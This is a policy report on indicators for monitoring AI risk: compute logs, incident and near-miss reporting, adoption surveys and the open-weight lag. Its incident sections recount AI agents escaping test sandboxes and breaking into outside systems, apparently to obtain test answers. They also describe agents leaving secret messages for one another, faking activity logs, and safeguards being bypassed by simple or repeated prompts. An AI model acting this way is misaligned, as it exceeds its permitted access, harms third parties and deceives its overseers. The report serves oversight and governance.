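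A disagreement over Anthropic's August risk report shows how much can depend on private figures. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

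By early November, Anthropic had stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires overall progress to double, plausibly because of AI. Cotra, after reading METR's public report, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. The interval is 1.5 to 2.8, so nobody can be sure whether the true figure is above or below 2. Officials would have learned more in August from "about 1.97, and rising" than from "not yet 2". A government that relies on such assessments should have the right to read the unredacted evidence and should ask for estimates with their ranges. There is not yet an agreed trigger that determines how it should act on them.

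### A log of every chip-hour

Readers have to take Anthropic's word for most of what it published about its compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way for outsiders to check such figures without seeing a company's code or data.

Each company would keep a database of all its computing jobs, recording each job's chip-hours, the type of chip, who started it and, where relevant, the model and data involved. The company would convert all chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and use AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs. Work with any benefit for capabilities would count as capabilities research, even if it also helped safety. Every two weeks or so, the company would publish only the totals, along with its methods and estimated error. An auditor would check the totals against the database.

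In the authors' invented example, a company that has not slowed down reports these shares:

| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% |
| Serving customers, with the results later used in training | 2% |
| Serving customers, other | 19% |
| Classifiers that look for misuse | 4% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

In a second example, where a slowdown is in force, capabilities research falls to 20% and serving customers rises to 51%. The public could see a change of that size without learning what the company was researching.

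The company would also describe perhaps 30 projects that it had classed as outside capabilities research, chosen at random with probability proportional to the compute they used. If it had mislabeled a quarter of that compute, the sample would almost certainly include at least one mislabeled project. If it had mislabeled 5%, the sample would include none about a fifth of the time. The auditor would still have to recognize a mislabeled project from its description, which could be difficult when the same experiment serves both safety and capabilities.

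Officials could check the total against the known capacity of clusters. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents supplies 33.6 million chip-hours in two weeks. If the log accounts for only 25 million, including idle time, about a quarter of the site's compute is missing from the log. This check would not reveal chips that a company secretly rents elsewhere, one of the loopholes that worry Dean and Larsen most. They consider the basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to cheat, but argue that further auditing could limit the error to about 6%. For monitoring, where companies have less to gain from cheating, the basic method would be a large improvement on occasional voluntary figures.

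### A model hidden for a year

Suppose a company trains a model far better than any on the market and uses it only internally for a year. Meanwhile it releases products slightly better than its competitors', as the leading company does in the scenario *AI 2027*. The main indicators would respond roughly like this:

| Indicator | Likely change | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmarks and time horizons | None from the hidden model | Everyone |
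| Government tests before release | None, unless they cover internal models | Evaluators |
| Training compute | One large run before the year begins | The company, and officials if it reports the run |
| Computing clusters | No distinctive change | Outside analysts |
| Internal inference | A sustained rise | The company, and readers of a compute log |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Probably a rise | The company, and officials if it reports confidentially |
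| AI subversion incidents | Uncertain | The company, if its monitoring works |

If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months inside the company, its best model at the end of the year would have about ten times the horizon of its best model at the start. Officials who saw only released models might instead conclude that the frontier was slowing down and that open-weight models were catching up with the best closed ones.

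According to Mogensen and Stockton, Cotra proposes that companies publish their highest internal benchmark scores on a fixed schedule, for example every three months. A company could then no longer conceal an advance simply by delaying a release. Under the same assumptions, the published scores would be at most three months out of date, and the time horizon would grow about 1.8-fold in that time. The company would not have to release the model or describe how it works.

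The weakness is that a company can publish only the scores it has. It could avoid testing its best model, test it half-heartedly or choose benchmarks on which every recent model does well. A workable rule would require a company to test any model that its staff use widely for research, using a fixed set of tests and an outside evaluator with access to the model. Some tests would have to be ones that no model can yet complete, so that a large advance would show in the scores. High scores would still not prove that AI was speeding up research, which is why Cotra also wants evidence of productivity and of how much authority companies give to AI.

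Cotra would make most of this information public, while Chan and colleagues recommend confidential reporting for the four metrics above, possibly as industry-wide totals. Cotra doubts that totals would hide much, because there are so few frontier companies that people could guess whose figures they were. Cotra also fears that a small agency without enough technical expertise would misread confidential evidence, or fail to persuade anyone when it raised an alarm.

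METR's experience supports both confidential access and publication. It learned more from confidential evidence than any outsider could, but other researchers could not examine most of its reasoning. Companies should publish benchmark scores and broad compute shares, which reveal relatively little about how to build a better model. Records of decisions and subversion incidents can expose strategy and security weaknesses, so a government needs confidential access to them and its own staff who can interpret them.

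## Incidents and near misses

A company's internal records can also show when an AI system did something that nobody wanted. Such incidents are the most direct evidence of danger, because they involve real systems and sometimes real victims. But a government that waits for them may act only after the harm it hoped to prevent. How much warning incidents give depends largely on whether anyone also records near misses, the events that almost caused harm.

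### Hazards, near misses and harm

A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, such as a test environment that accidentally has a route to the internet. If an AI agent finds that route, the event is a near miss if staff stop the agent before it reaches anyone else's computers, and a harm event if it breaks into another company's computers. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses "incident" for both near misses and harm events, but notes that experts had not agreed on a definition by July 2025.

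Governments still define incidents differently. Under the EU AI Act, a "serious incident" requires actual harm. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, October 2026 guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA (signals intelligence) and CISA (civilian cyber defense), does not require harm. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits on its task or human oversight of it. An action counts as instructed if an outsider tricked the agent into it.

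If an agent under test gets onto the open internet without permission but does nothing there, the event is a near miss in the 2025 paper's terms. It is probably a control incident under the American guidance, but it is not a serious incident under the EU's definition. Two governments monitoring the same laboratory for a year could therefore report very different totals.

### What each kind of record counts

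| Source | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| News collections | Events that reached the press | Most events inside companies, and most near misses |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophes, deaths or injuries from model theft or loss of control, and some dangerous deception by models | Nearly everything less serious |
| EU AI Act | Serious harm involving the most powerful general-purpose models | Near misses, and possibly models that are not on the market |
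| Voluntary disclosure | What a company finds and chooses to publish | What it does not look for or prefers to keep quiet |

The best-known collections of AI incidents reported in the news are the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. Both are cheap and public, and they cover more than the largest developers. But they can't include events that no outsider has heard of, and their totals rise when journalists become more interested in AI.

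Mandatory reports can reveal events that journalists would never find. Under California's SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From the beginning of 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours, using essentially the same definition of an incident. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, conclude that no escape by an AI agent has yet clearly met that definition. The public cannot request the California reports. The state will publish its first summary in 2027, according to CalMatters (2025).

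The EU AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that no deadline clearly applies when a model behaves in ways nobody intended but causes no concrete harm.

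Voluntary disclosures contain the most detail about near misses. In November 2026 the evaluation company Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI each published an account of a test in which agents given an impossible task tried to get into Epoch AI's live website. Neely (2026) notes in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* that nobody was harmed and no regulator required either account. However, both organizations had a reason to be open because each knew the other could publish, and a developer that finds a problem nobody else has noticed lacks that reason.

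Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how they use the agreement.

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting, since each can catch events the others miss. Even a combined system would have trouble with open-weight models, because developers may never learn what their models did on other people's computers. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) warns that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools by early 2026. Rules that apply only to frontier developers would leave out most of those tools.

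### Why raw counts mislead

As with AI subversion incidents, the count depends on more than how dangerous AI systems are:

reported incidents = amount of use × incidents per use × share reported.

The last term includes detection, since nobody can report an incident that nobody noticed. In this invented example, the use of AI agents triples and reporting improves:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
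| Agent runs | 1 million | 3 million |
| Incidents | 100 | 200 |
| Incidents per million runs | 100 | 67 |
| Share reported | 20% | 60% |
| Reported incidents | 20 | 120 |

Incidents have doubled while use has tripled, so the rate per run has fallen by a third. But officials receive six times as many reports, and from those alone they might conclude that agents had become much more dangerous. The total still matters, because a lower rate does not help the victims of 200 incidents. However, officials need to know the amount of use to tell whether safety is improving, and few incident collections record it.

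Reports can also surge because developers are looking harder for incidents. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had breached another company, other developers quickly found similar incidents that they had not previously discovered or disclosed, according to Matias and Zhang. A chart of these incidents by disclosure date would show a sudden increase in the summer of 2026, even though some happened earlier. Every record should therefore include the dates when the incident happened, when the company detected it and when the company reported it.

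Incident counts also depend on what counts as one incident. People first believed that one or two OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, but the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that outside investigators put the number at about 700. Most databases would still record a single incident. Severity scores would help, but the American guidance leaves them for future work.

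### The test breaches of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards switched off. Without being told to, agents escaped from the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to get the answers to the test.

OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describe two of them, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives the dates of the breach.

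| Date | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees models reaching the open internet from their test environment | OpenAI |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity, and on-call staff let the test continue | OpenAI |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise part of Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face, which detects and stops the intrusion |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it | The public, but not whose agent it was |
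| July 19 | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own network | OpenAI |
| July 20 | OpenAI realizes that its agents were probably responsible | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role | The public |

Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI, whose agents carried it out, did. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

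Outsiders learned much of the rest on August 26, when OpenAI published its technical report alongside Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, they could examine only the period from June 26 to July 13, and they agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. The late-May warning came before that period, so the investigation could not show why OpenAI continued testing afterward.

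Other developers had similar failures. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup error had left the tests connected to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that its models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt at concealment. Meta also disclosed a breach. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Fischer and Presta write that Google told the public nearly two months later, when a newspaper asked for comment.

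Delays in detecting and reporting incidents were sometimes longer outside hacking tests. After discovering that an agent had breached a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, OpenAI took a month to tell the government, which it did by emailing a general inbox. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

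A monitoring office can learn more from detection delays than from the number of breaches. OpenAI took eight days from the start of the Hugging Face compromise to detect suspicious activity, while Anthropic took about two months to notice the police tip. Detection times do not depend on how widely people use AI, and a company whose times are getting longer is losing track of its agents. But they cover only incidents that someone eventually detected, so the office should also record how often outsiders noticed first.

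### Why California did not require a report

On August 10, a deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services told state legislators that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of the law's four categories of critical safety incident require actual harm, from bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The breach caused no harm of this kind.

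The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats the breach as excluded because it began during a safety evaluation. Arnold and Llerena argue more convincingly that the exclusion probably does not apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. In July, Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether the agents had deceived anyone, but the August investigation found that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. The last condition is the hardest to meet because the breach caused limited damage, far short of a catastrophe.

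The deception finding came 16 days after the hearing. A developer that must decide within 15 days whether to report may not yet know whether its model deceived it. Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires companies to establish the facts that a report is supposed to uncover. They would instead require companies to report events that are unexpected, show advanced ability in a dangerous field, or reveal a security failure. The Hugging Face breach meets all three criteria.

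A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That limit is reasonable, since the office would learn little about AI from an ordinary stolen password. But a law on frontier AI should require companies to report an agent that breaks out of a test and into another company. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

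The EU learned more, partly because OpenAI chose to notify it. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office considered the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. The Office's powers are still uncertain. The reporting duty applies once a model is on the market, and OpenAI says that the model chiefly responsible was a research model it never released. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers testing. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

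In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed mandatory incident reporting among the measures missing from British rules.

### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published on September 18, 2026, makes seven recommendations for American states and the EU. The two most useful for early warning are to require reports of near misses and to include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Together they would probably have covered what OpenAI observed in late May, which involved an unreleased model and had not yet led to a break-in at Hugging Face.

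The other five concern what happens afterward:

- Independent investigators would examine sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. OpenAI would then not have been able to rule out questions about its own safeguards.
- Developers would make it easier to trace an agent to its operator. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it several days before it learned whose agent it was.
- Rules would specify which data developers have to preserve.
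- Governments would try out "safe harbors", which give companies some legal protection when they report early and candidly.
- Developers would have to plan how to fix failures, regulators would check that they did so, and the whole industry would learn the lessons.

Safe harbors are the most contentious of these. Hoefer points out that a candid report is as valuable to someone suing or prosecuting the company as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Without protection, lawyers will advise companies to write as little as possible, but too much protection would let a company escape the consequences of its negligence by reporting it. A sensible compromise would stop courts from using the report itself against the company but let them use other evidence of what it did.

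A near-miss rule also needs a lower limit. Anthropic's real-time monitor blocked at least 20,000 agent actions in August, and some of those could count as near misses under a broad definition. No ministry could read that many reports each month. Companies could instead send monthly totals for routine blocks and a full account whenever an agent got past a safeguard. Arnold and Llerena similarly suggest periodic, aggregated reports for most events, with rapid notice only for the most severe.

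### The American federal response

Until October, the federal government had no general process for receiving such reports. Early that month, Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice version failed to load. The department processed none of them. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. At its first formal meeting a few days later, the group put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process.

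On October 16, NIST, NSA and CISA published guidance with ten practices for preventing, detecting and responding to incidents. If an incident occurs, the agencies ask companies to preserve evidence, contain the agent involved, strengthen controls before restarting it, and notify the government. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) calls this the most detailed federal guidance on securing the environments where companies test models.

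The guidance would have treated the Hugging Face breach as a control incident regardless of the damage, so its definition is much better suited to early warning than California's. But compliance is voluntary, and Fischer and Presta find no federal law that clearly requires companies to report escapes. Without one, a quarter without reports could mean either that there were no incidents or that companies didn't report them.

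### Whether near misses give early warning

Harm events are lagging indicators almost by definition. Near misses also lag behind the capability, because an agent that has escaped from a test environment was already able to escape. But near misses can come before the harm, as the two warnings at OpenAI did.

If a law had required OpenAI to report those warnings within California's 15-day deadline, officials would have learned of the late-May observation by mid-June, about four weeks before the breach. The report on the June 27 alert could have arrived as late as July 12, after the breach had begun. With a 72-hour deadline, that report would have arrived by June 30, eleven days before the breach.

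Officials would still have had to act on the report. OpenAI had both warnings and continued testing. A government could have asked for a pause, or at least told other developers to check their own test environments. Those developers quickly found similar incidents once they looked, so an alert in June might have started the search a month earlier.

Aviation has a close precedent for tracking near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots did not receive the warning. The disaster led the US government to set up a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA does not regulate airlines, and the regulator generally waives penalties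 for pilots who promptly report unintentional violations.

Near misses are also useful because they are so common. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that they are 300 times as common as harm events. At that ratio, an industry with one harm event a year would have about 25 near misses a month. Officials could notice a doubling to 50 within a month or two, but they would need many years to be sure that harm events had doubled. The ratio is doubtful, however, because the same paper cites hospital studies in which 82% of safety events caused no injury, or between four and five harmless events for each harmful one. The ratio evidently depends on how minor an event people record, so nobody should use it to predict AI accidents.

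The comparison with aviation has other limits. Aviation authorities know how many flights there are, but no government knows how many tasks AI agents attempt. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, while developers replace a model within months, so a near miss with one model may reveal little about the next one. This limit matters less for the 2026 breaches, because poorly isolated test environments contributed to them, and those environments can outlast any one model. Close calls may also be harder to recognize with AI agents than in aviation, where pilots can usually spot them. Unlike an aircraft, an AI agent may also falsify the records of its own activity.

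The biggest difference from aviation is that AI incidents can be deliberate, whereas most aviation accidents are unintentional. Someone who tries to build a biological weapon with an open-weight model and fails will not report the attempt, and the model's developer will probably never know about it. Near-miss reporting is therefore much better suited to accidents and loss of control inside companies that keep good logs. For deliberate misuse, officials have to rely more on capability tests.

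## Adoption and the spread of capabilities

Incident counts are hard to interpret without knowing how much people use AI, which adoption surveys partly measure. The spread of AI, usually called diffusion, includes how many people and firms use it, what they let it do, and who can obtain a given capability. These can change independently. Half a country's offices could start drafting emails with a chatbot without any criminal gaining a new skill, and a developer could publish a model with expert hacking ability without changing the number of firms that use AI.

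### How the Census Bureau counts users

The main American source is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The Bureau samples about 1.2 million businesses with employees, splits them into six panels and asks each business to respond every 12 weeks for a year, according to a summary on the National Academies website. About 200,000 businesses are therefore due to respond every two weeks, and few other AI indicators are updated as often.

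The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. According to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*, the share was 19.8% by May 3, with 39.7% in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and about 14% in retail. Among firms with at least 250 employees, it was 37%. In August, the latest reading on Poleg's dashboard showed a similar pattern, with about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest using AI.

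The share of firms using AI understates the share of workers whose employer uses it, because large firms employ so many people. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney et al., 2026) found that 18% of firms used AI last winter, but that those firms accounted for 32% of employment. It also found that most of these firms used AI narrowly, with 57% using it in three or fewer business functions.

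The survey also asks firms about their plans, and their answers have predicted actual use fairly well. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that actual use at the end of June was in line with that. Last winter, firms' answers implied a rate of 22% within six months. The May figure was about two percentage points below that, before the six months were up.

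### How the question changes the answer

Until October 2025, the US Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November it changed this to "any of its business functions". The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) shows that the new wording raised measured adoption from about 10% to 17% by including firms that used AI for marketing, administration or finance. The increase therefore does not reflect a sudden rise in AI use.

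European statisticians show firms a list of eight AI technologies and ask whether they use any of them for any purpose. Of the EU firms that do, 35% use AI in marketing and sales and 21% in production. In early 2025, 7% of American firms used AI in production. Economists at the St. Louis Fed assumed that the ratio of total use to production use was the same as in Europe, and estimated that 34% of American firms used AI for some purpose. When the Census Bureau later asked firms about use for any purpose, it found half that rate. The economists suspect that a single general question misses uses that a list would bring to mind, and the Bureau's supplementary surveys, which have longer lists, do find higher rates.

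The firm survey's old wording misled researchers, and several early papers concluded that businesses were adopting AI slowly. The survey put AI use at 5% to 7%, while surveys of workers suggested that 35% to 40% of Americans used AI on the job. The St. Louis Fed attributes most of this gap to the wording of the firm survey's question.

An official can join the two parts of the series by assuming that the new question always gives 1.7 times the old figure, as it did in late 2025. The 7% of early 2025 then becomes about 12%. But the ratio probably changes as AI spreads from one department to another. A statistics office that has to change a question should ask each version to a random half of its sample for a few months, to measure the ratio more than once.

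### What people let AI do

A firm that uses AI to polish its advertisements and a firm whose AI agents pay its invoices both answer yes to the Census question. Companies that run AI models can see more about how the models are used. For the Anthropic Economic Index, Anthropic samples conversations with its Claude models. An automated system matches each conversation to a US Department of Labor list of occupational tasks and classifies whether the person handed over the task or worked through it with the model. In the September 2025 edition, people handed over the task in about half of the conversations in Anthropic's own app, while businesses that had connected Claude to their own software did so in 77% of their use.

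Usage data of this kind records what people did, so it doesn't depend on what a manager knows or remembers. But it covers only one company's customers, and the company decides what to publish. It also misses much of the use of open-weight models. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) points out that a cloud company hosting an open-weight model still handles its usage data, but that people can also run such models on their own hardware, where collecting data at scale would be difficult.

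Giving a model a task is different from giving it authority to act. Someone may ask Claude to write a payment instruction, then check it and send it themselves. The risk is greater when the model can send the payment itself, and a conversation record may not show whether it can.

### Exposure

Adoption figures roughly measure exposure, meaning how many people or services a fault in an AI system could affect. The expected damage also depends on how likely the fault is and how badly each person or service would be affected. Adoption is only a rough measure because exposure also depends on how many users rely on the same model. If 20% of hospitals use AI to schedule operations and all use the same model, one bad update could disrupt 20% of hospitals. If they are spread evenly over five models, it could disrupt 4%.

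Adoption rates do not measure when new dangers arrive. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview brought one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, but only selected organizations could use it. The Census figure stayed between 17% and 20% throughout that winter and spring. Giving the model to 1,000 American businesses that had never used AI would have raised the national rate by less than 0.02 percentage points, because the country has roughly six million businesses with employees. The only large change in the series came in November 2025, when the Bureau changed its question. An official who relied on adoption to detect new dangers would have mistaken that change for a warning and missed the jump in hacking ability the following April.

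More frequent surveys would not fix this, because a strong model can be dangerous even when it has hardly any users. How widely a system is used matters much more for accidents in systems that people already rely on.

The adoption data nearest to risk concerns agents with authority to act in critical services, such as hospitals, power grids, water supply and payments. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments request figures on AI use in each industry, on how far applications let a model use tools, and on how often the companies hosting models suffer outages. These would show officials where to look. To learn how much could go wrong, a regulator would also have to question the operators of critical services:

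| Question for operators | What a high reading could justify |
|---|---|
| Which actions can an agent take without a person's approval? | Requiring approval for actions that are hard to reverse |
| Which model does the agent run on, and who else in the sector uses it? | Requiring a backup from another developer |
| How long could the service run with the agent switched off? | Minimum staffing and regular drills |

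A minister would know how to respond to a survey finding that a third of water companies let agents change chemical doses without approval, but it is much harder to name a decision that depends on whether 20% or 25% of all firms use AI. Governments can also compel answers to such surveys. Stein and colleagues cite the UK's Digital Economy Act 2017, which lets the national statistics office require businesses to submit data.

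### How to calculate the open-weight lag

Who can obtain a capability depends mainly on when developers release it and in what form. The open-weight lag is how long a capability stays available only through closed models, whose developers can monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days between the first day a publicly available closed model matched or beat its score on an index of many tests and the day the open-weight model was released. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scores 337 on an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on September 1, and Kimi's weights came out on November 4, so the lag at release was 64 days.

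By December 3, no better open-weight model had appeared, and the lag had grown to 93 days. It will keep growing by a day each day until one does. The 64-day and 93-day figures are both correct. The first is the time from Fable 5.1's appearance in September until anyone could download an equally capable model, and the second is how far the best downloadable model trailed on December 3.

#### Why the estimates differ

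In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity, as Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind it, which come from a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index built from hacking tests:

| Model | Type | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | March | 157 |
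| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | Late summer | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | April | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed, restricted | April | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | Closed | By October | 171 |

GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scores between a model from March and two from April, so its estimated lag is seven months if measured from the March model and six if measured from the April ones. Raschka's rule measures the lag from the first closed model to match or beat the score, which would give six months. Mantell and Stewart add that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

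Epoch AI's estimate differs from Raschka's three months mostly because Epoch AI compared hacking ability, while Raschka used a general index. Raschka also had a newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out almost three weeks after Epoch AI published its estimate. Epoch AI's figures for general ability are closer to Raschka's. Its research list, *Open-weight models*, gives about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

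Open-weight models are sometimes as close to closed models in hacking as they are in general capability. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 did about as well on short hacking tasks as closed models released four months earlier, which matches Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag. On long simulated attacks, it only matched a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests, and it can't tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

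The measured lag of open models can depend more on the choice of tests than on the field. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post that used 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to tests they have seen. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat two leading American models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on CyberGym, a public test of finding known software flaws. An official who relied on that test would have concluded that there was no lag. Governments should calculate the lag separately for each dangerous capability, using private tests where they can.

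### The lag as preparation time

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models before attackers have anything similar without safeguards. Suppose a closed model first shows a new hacking ability at the beginning of April. With a lag of six to seven months, anyone could download that ability around October or November. Suppose also that governments need a month to understand what has changed, and that hospitals and utilities then need four months to fix the weaknesses it can exploit. The result depends heavily on which lag the government assumes:

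| Lag | Ability becomes downloadable | Position of defenders |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months (Kimi K3.1 Pro at release) | Early June | 3 months late |
| 3 months (Raschka, December) | Early July | 2 months late |
| 4 months (low end of AISI's range) | Early August | 1 month late |
| 6–7 months (Epoch AI, cybersecurity) | Early October to early November | 1–2 months to spare |

Epoch AI's figure is the best single guide for a hacking ability, but it would be unwise to plan on it alone. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an online chart based on another Artificial Analysis index, shows lags at release ranging from 9.8 months for DeepSeek-V3 to 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A government should finish the most urgent repairs within the shortest plausible lag and use the central estimate for the rest.

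#### What happened after April 2026

The selected organizations that received Mythos Preview in April used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic analysis published on September 29 (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The analysis concluded that open-weight models could now build complete exploits by themselves, a little over five months after Mythos Preview.

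Epoch AI's index still placed GLM-5.3 five points below Mythos Preview in October. But an attacker only needs a model that is good enough for the attack in question, even if it is worse than the best model on average. The time to prepare for a particular attack can therefore run out before the index shows that open-weight models have caught up.

Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update that contains it. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 worked backward from such fixes to build working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that this was a controlled test and that more than 200 million people use the browser. Once attackers have a model like GLM-5.3, publishing a fix can reveal the flaw to them, so defenders have to deliver updates faster than before as well as find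 flaws early.

Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so officials should want confirmation from an independent source. AISI had similar results with earlier models. Safeguards hardly hindered its tests of recent open-weight models, and when DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, a few repeated attempts were enough to get it to comply.

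Open-weight models can be cheap to use as well. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2. In the same kind of comparison, it paid $12.50 for Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The largest open-weight models need powerful servers, which an attacker would have to rent or buy. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year or less. If that still holds, models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview will run on a good home computer by about April 2027, and even the companies that rent out servers won't be able to see who is using them.

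### What could shorten or lengthen the lag

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers, often with the reasoning behind them, and trains its own model to produce similar text. This can be much easier than discovering the same skills through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained an open model of 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples produced with R1, and the model scored 72.6% on AIME, a school mathematics contest. The same starting model scored only 47% when trained directly with reinforcement learning.

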